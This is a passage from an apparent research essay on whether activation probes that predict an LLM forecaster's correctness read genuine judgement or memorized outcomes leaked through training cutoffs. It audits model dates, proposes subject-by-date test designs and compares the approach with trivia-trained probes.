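Part of the difference comes from prompts that contain the answer, which raise the model's accuracy from 26–33% to 86–94%. The model's overall accuracy was about 37%, which implies that roughly 12% of prompts contained the answer. A probe that detected only whether a prompt contained the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64 (0.58 to 0.70 at the extremes of those ranges), so something else must account for the rest of the 0.76.

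Old background knowledge is one possible reason a correctness probe scores well on questions that resolved after the cutoff. One such test question is where Rangers and Club Brugge will play the second leg of their Champions League tie in August 2025. The retrieval system found no articles for it. The answer is the Jan Breydel Stadium, Brugge's home ground, so a model that learned years ago where Brugge plays can answer without forecasting. The probe can then score well on the question by detecting that the model has learned this fact.

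Results from the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster suggest that such questions are common. Sarfati and colleagues made this model answer immediately and measured how concentrated its probability was on a single answer. On the third of test questions where it was most concentrated, the model was right about 56% of the time, although only 16% of those prompts contained the answer. Even if it got all of that 16% right, it must have been right on almost half of the others. This result is based on the model's outputs, and it doesn't distinguish stored facts from good inference.

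A high score on clean questions therefore shows that the probe can predict when the model will be right about later events. It doesn't show that the model's answers are right because of its judgement rather than its general knowledge.

### A date audit of the three models

All the training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, and all the test questions between May and August 2025. Whether they are exposed or clean differs between the three models.

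| Model | What is known about its training | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Base model released in April 2025; further training on questions up to April 2025 | Exposed | Clean, if Eternis used no later text |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Technical report from 2025; Sarfati and colleagues give no cutoff | Possibly exposed | Unknown |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Released in January 2026; Sarfati and colleagues give no cutoff | Possibly exposed | Possibly exposed |

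The forecaster's test set is probably free of leakage. The base model's weights had not changed since April 2025, and Sarfati and colleagues say the forecasting models were trained on OpenForesight's training split. The release-date rule alone does not rule out leakage, because Eternis described its forecasting models in March 2026, months after the last test event.

GLM-4.7-Flash was released after every test event. OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), a listing from a service that gives access to many developers' models, dates the release to 19 January 2026 but gives no knowledge cutoff, though the developer may have published one elsewhere. The AUROC of 0.768 is consistent with training text that ended before May 2025, which could not contain the outcomes of the test questions, and with training text that ran to that autumn, which could contain all of them.

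Breaking the results down by resolution date or model cutoff could help settle this, but Sarfati and colleagues do not do so. Chandak and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models they tested fell gradually from May to August 2025, as expected for events further in the future. If Eternis-Forecaster's accuracy falls in the same way on questions whose prompts do not contain the answer, while GLM-4.7-Flash's stays level, then GLM-4.7-Flash, the newer model, probably remembers some outcomes. With only 47 questions in August, the comparison would miss all but a large difference.

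A better test would use newer questions. OpenForesight now includes 330 questions from Al Jazeera's coverage in the first quarter of 2026, and those that resolved after 19 January are clean for GLM-4.7-Flash under the release-date rule. Their prompts contain almost no retrieved articles, so a researcher could add some and then score the existing probe on these questions.

### Training the forecaster and the probe on the same questions

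Unlike the GLM models, the forecaster had already been trained by reinforcement learning on the questions that Sarfati and colleagues used to train its probes. This training rewarded correct answers, so the model may have memorized some of them even if its pretraining text never mentioned them.

The gap between a probe's average probability and the model's actual accuracy can't exceed the probe's ECE, so on the test set it is at most 4.4 percentage points. If the probe had learned only that the model is usually right, because it often was on questions it had already been trained on, its probabilities would be far too high on new questions. But a probe could also learn to give lower probabilities whenever the model doesn't remember the answer. It would then stay well calibrated on the test set despite having learned to detect memory, so the low ECE doesn't show that the training labels were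 free of leakage.

The GLM probes reached similar AUROCs even though Sarfati and colleagues left those models' weights unchanged, so a model probably doesn't need to be trained on the training split for its probe to score this high. This doesn't settle the question for Eternis-Forecaster, because the GLM models may have learned many of the same outcomes from ordinary news text.

Sarfati and colleagues could make a first estimate of how much leakage helps using data they already have. They held out 10% of the training questions, about 5,200, to decide when to stop training each probe. The forecasting model had been trained on these questions, but the probe's weights had not been fitted to them. They could compare the probe's AUROC and the model's accuracy on these questions with the same figures on the test set, subject to the usual caution about the recency effect.

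### Leaks the study does control

In the GLM experiments, a more immediate leak was possible because a probe could pick up the model's stated confidence from the text. The probes read the reasoning up to the final answer block, but GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer earlier, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes writes its probability in the middle of the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases and compared the probe's AUROC with that of the stated probability on the rest.

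| Model | Test runs left, out of 2,960 | Probe's AUROC advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 423 | +0.055 | −0.006 to +0.111 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,747 | +0.110 | +0.069 to +0.149 |

The ranking advantage is therefore uncertain for GLM-4.7-Flash, and Sarfati and colleagues present their results for this model as mainly about calibration. The advantage remains for GLM-4.5-Air.

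They also checked for duplicate questions. Some splits of OpenForesight share question IDs, in 429 cases, but the two questions with the same ID always have different titles and answers. The test questions share no IDs with the training questions. This check finds only exact matches, so differently worded questions about the same event could still be in different splits.

With shuffled labels, the GLM probes performed near chance. Reasoning length did not explain GLM-4.5-Air's result. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a probe trained on prompts in the test set's format did about as well as one trained on the differently built training prompts, so the format change probably made little difference.

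None of these checks can detect knowledge-cutoff leakage. Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between the activations and the outcomes, whether it comes from judgement or memory, so a probe that relies entirely on memory would also fall to chance. The checks on drafted answers and duplicate questions cover only the text that the probe receives, so they can't detect an outcome stored in the model's weights.

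The GLM experiments also used retrieved articles chosen by an improved selection method. Chandak and colleagues had restricted retrieval to articles published at least a month before resolution. Sarfati and colleagues do not appear to say whether the new method keeps that gap. Without it, a later article could put the answer in the prompt.

### Changing the subject and the date

An out-of-domain check tests a probe on subjects or question formats that were absent from its training set. Researchers often treat success on such a check as evidence that the probe has learned something general. But a forecasting probe might succeed by detecting the model's memory of outcomes, which can also work across subjects. For example, if a probe is trained on 2024 elections and tested on 2024 sport, the model's training data may include the results of both.

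Changing only the date doesn't show whether a probe relies on patterns specific to the subject. Suppose most training questions about whether a bill will pass by a deadline resolve to no. A probe that has learned this pattern will also do well on next year's bills, without using the model's beliefs about them. A researcher therefore needs to vary the subject and the date both separately and together.

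The design trains the probe on exposed questions about one group of subjects, then tests it on four sets of questions it was not trained on.

| | Exposed questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects | Memory, surface cues and forecasting can all help | Surface cues and forecasting can help |
| New subjects | Memory and forecasting can help | Only forecasting that carries over to new subjects can help |

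Adding a third signal to the earlier two-signal example shows why the last test set matters. The new signal is a surface cue that is right 70% of the time on the training subjects and 50% of the time on others. The honest and memory signals are unchanged. The cue's best weight is ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85, which is larger than the honest signal's 0.62. The probe's prediction matches the memory signal when there is one and the surface cue when there isn't.

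| Accuracy in the example | Exposed questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects | 85% | 70% |
| New subjects | 77% | 50% |

A test that changes only the subject gives 77% accuracy, and one that changes only the date gives 70%. A researcher who ran just one of these tests might conclude that the probe generalizes, but its accuracy on clean questions about new subjects is no better than chance. The activations still contain the genuine signal, but the probe follows the surface cue whenever the two disagree. The genuine signal still affects the ranking, so the AUROC on these questions is 0.58 rather than 0.5, compared with 0.65 for a probe that used the genuine signal alone. Scoring by AUROC as well as accuracy can therefore reveal a usable signal that a better training set would bring out.

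Suppose that the probe does well on exposed questions about its training subjects. The other three scores can then form eight patterns.

| Same subjects, clean | New subjects, exposed | New subjects, clean | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The probe reads something that survives both changes, such as judgement or relevant background knowledge |
| Low | High | Low | The probe reads memory, or the recency effect is large |
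| High | Low | Low | The probe relies on surface cues or on skill specific to the training subjects |
| High | High | Low | Memory and surface cues each make up for the absence of the other, as in the example |
| Low | Low | Low | The probe has overfitted, or it reads memories or cues tied to particular people and events |
| Low | Low | High | The test sets probably differ in difficulty |
| High | Low | High | The exposed questions on new subjects are probably harder than the rest |
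| Low | High | High | The clean questions on the training subjects are probably harder than the rest |

"High" here should mean clearly above a text-only baseline tested under the same change of subject and date. For a correctness probe, the researcher should also report the model's own accuracy on each test set, because leakage changes the labels too.

### Sky Sports and Al Jazeera

Sarfati and colleagues also tested their probe on other sources. On questions from Sky Sports, its ECE was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the model's stated probability. On questions from Al Jazeera, it was 0.140, compared with 0.178. The probe had lower error in both cases, but its error on Al Jazeera was more than three times its error on the main test set.

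As in the conclave example, a low ECE does not show that the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues report that the AUROC of the stated probability falls to 0.587 on Al Jazeera, but they give no AUROC for the probe on either source.

Neither Al Jazeera nor Sky Sports is clearly a new domain. Al Jazeera questions are absent from the training set but already appear in the main test set, so the additional ones mostly test later dates. Sky Sports is a new outlet with a much narrower focus, but the articles behind the training questions also cover sport. The months of the Sky Sports questions are not stated, and any questions from before May 2025 would come from the same period as the training questions.

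The format also changes, because the Sky Sports questions and the early 2026 Al Jazeera questions come with almost no retrieved articles. If the probe learned to detect answers in the news passages, it would lose that cue on these questions for a reason unrelated to subject or date.

In the two-by-two design, the main test set and the Al Jazeera questions both fall under clean questions on familiar subjects. The study reports no probe scores on exposed questions for Eternis-Forecaster, so the drop from exposed to clean questions can't be calculated. Its results are evidence that the probe works after the cutoff, but they don't show how much leakage would have raised its scores before the cutoff.

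### How far a trivia probe travels

A probe trained on trivia shows how well detecting stored facts carries over to new subjects. In the trivia experiment mentioned earlier, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained correctness probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their probe needs no gradual fitting. They average the activations for questions that the model later answered correctly, which gives a vector μ₁, and for those that it answered wrongly, which gives μ₀. The direction between the averages is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new question is

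(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, with μ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2.

They chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions that they then set aside, trained the probe on other trivia questions, and tested it on six kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier on embeddings of the same questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Example | Trivia-trained probe | Text-only classifier |
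|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | What the four holy books of Hinduism are called | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Cities | Which country Hungerford is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Notable people | When Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic medals | Who won team gymnastics gold in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | How many clips someone sold in two months | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

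On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A score on questions like those a probe was trained on is therefore poor evidence that it has found anything that can't be predicted from the wording, and Sarfati and colleagues report no comparable baseline for their 0.756. The probe had an advantage only on other subjects, where it beat the text-only classifier for all six models on cities, people and sums, and for five of the six on medals.

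The scores seem to follow how well the model knows something. Among the questions about people that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" were at the low end. But a question about a famous person can score high even when the answer is wrong. Mistral gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues caution that the signal does not capture correctness independently of memorization.

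In mathematics, the probe trained on trivia works on simple sums but fails on word problems that take several steps. Its scores on word problems stayed near chance however many trivia questions it was trained on. Probes trained on word problems did reasonably well on other word problems, so the activations do contain useful information, but the direction that works for trivia does not capture it.

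Most directions learned on the smaller sets were also nearly at right angles to one another, with cities and notable people among the few exceptions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of these probes had learned question-specific cues that happened to correlate with correct answers.

Sarfati and colleagues had more success with mathematics when they trained a probe on 3,999 mathematics problems. The probe read the activations just before the final answer and was tested on harder competition problems. For the original Qwen3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best alternative, which used the probabilities of the model's own tokens. For a version trained to state better-calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. Reading the activations after the reasoning probably also helped. The competitions took place between 2023 and early 2025, before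 the release of Qwen3-8B, so this is another test in which the questions are harder but could still have appeared in the model's training data.

### What this means for a probe that reads recall

If forecasting questions behave like these factual ones, a probe that has learned to detect stored facts should do well on exposed questions about new subjects. A leaking probe would therefore pass an out-of-domain check within the exposed period. It should have more trouble with clean questions, but not equally with all of them. It could still handle the question about the Jan Breydel Stadium, which depends on an old fact. It might fail on a question such as who will become prime minister, where the model has to weigh evidence, much as the trivia probe fails on word problems. These predictions rest on an analogy, since the trivia probe has never been run on dated forecasts.

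A researcher could test it directly by using a trivia probe as a baseline for a forecasting probe:

1. Train one correctness probe on trivia and another on forecasting questions, using the same model, layer, token position and method.
2. Choose the layer without looking at the forecasting test set.
3. Score both probes on the same clean forecasting questions.
4. Separate the questions that a long-established fact settles from those that depend on a new decision or event, and calculate both AUROCs for each group.

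If the trivia probe does almost as well as the forecasting probe, most of the forecasting probe's score could come from detecting that the model has the relevant facts. If the trivia probe falls to chance on the questions about new decisions while the forecasting probe stays well above chance, the forecasting probe has learned something it could not have learned from trivia. The result would be more convincing if the forecasting probe were also trained on clean questions, because remembered outcomes could not then explain the difference.

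The trivia results suggest that this would not take many training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust scores with as few as 160 questions, and with 2,560 they matched the scores from the full set of 48,540. A forecasting signal is probably weaker than a memory of a well-known fact, so a forecasting probe may need more questions.

A truth probe, which classifies complete statements as true or false, is a natural comparison for an outcome probe. Suppose a truth probe is trained on old facts, without any forecasting labels. If it accurately classifies a few hundred statements about close contests, such as "Yulia Svyrydenko became prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025", with half of the statements naming the loser, the model has probably stored the outcomes. Slocum and colleagues found that truth probes can classify planted claims the same way as known facts, so the method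 could plausibly detect outcomes learned from news text. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a truth probe can also fail on a new kind of statement.
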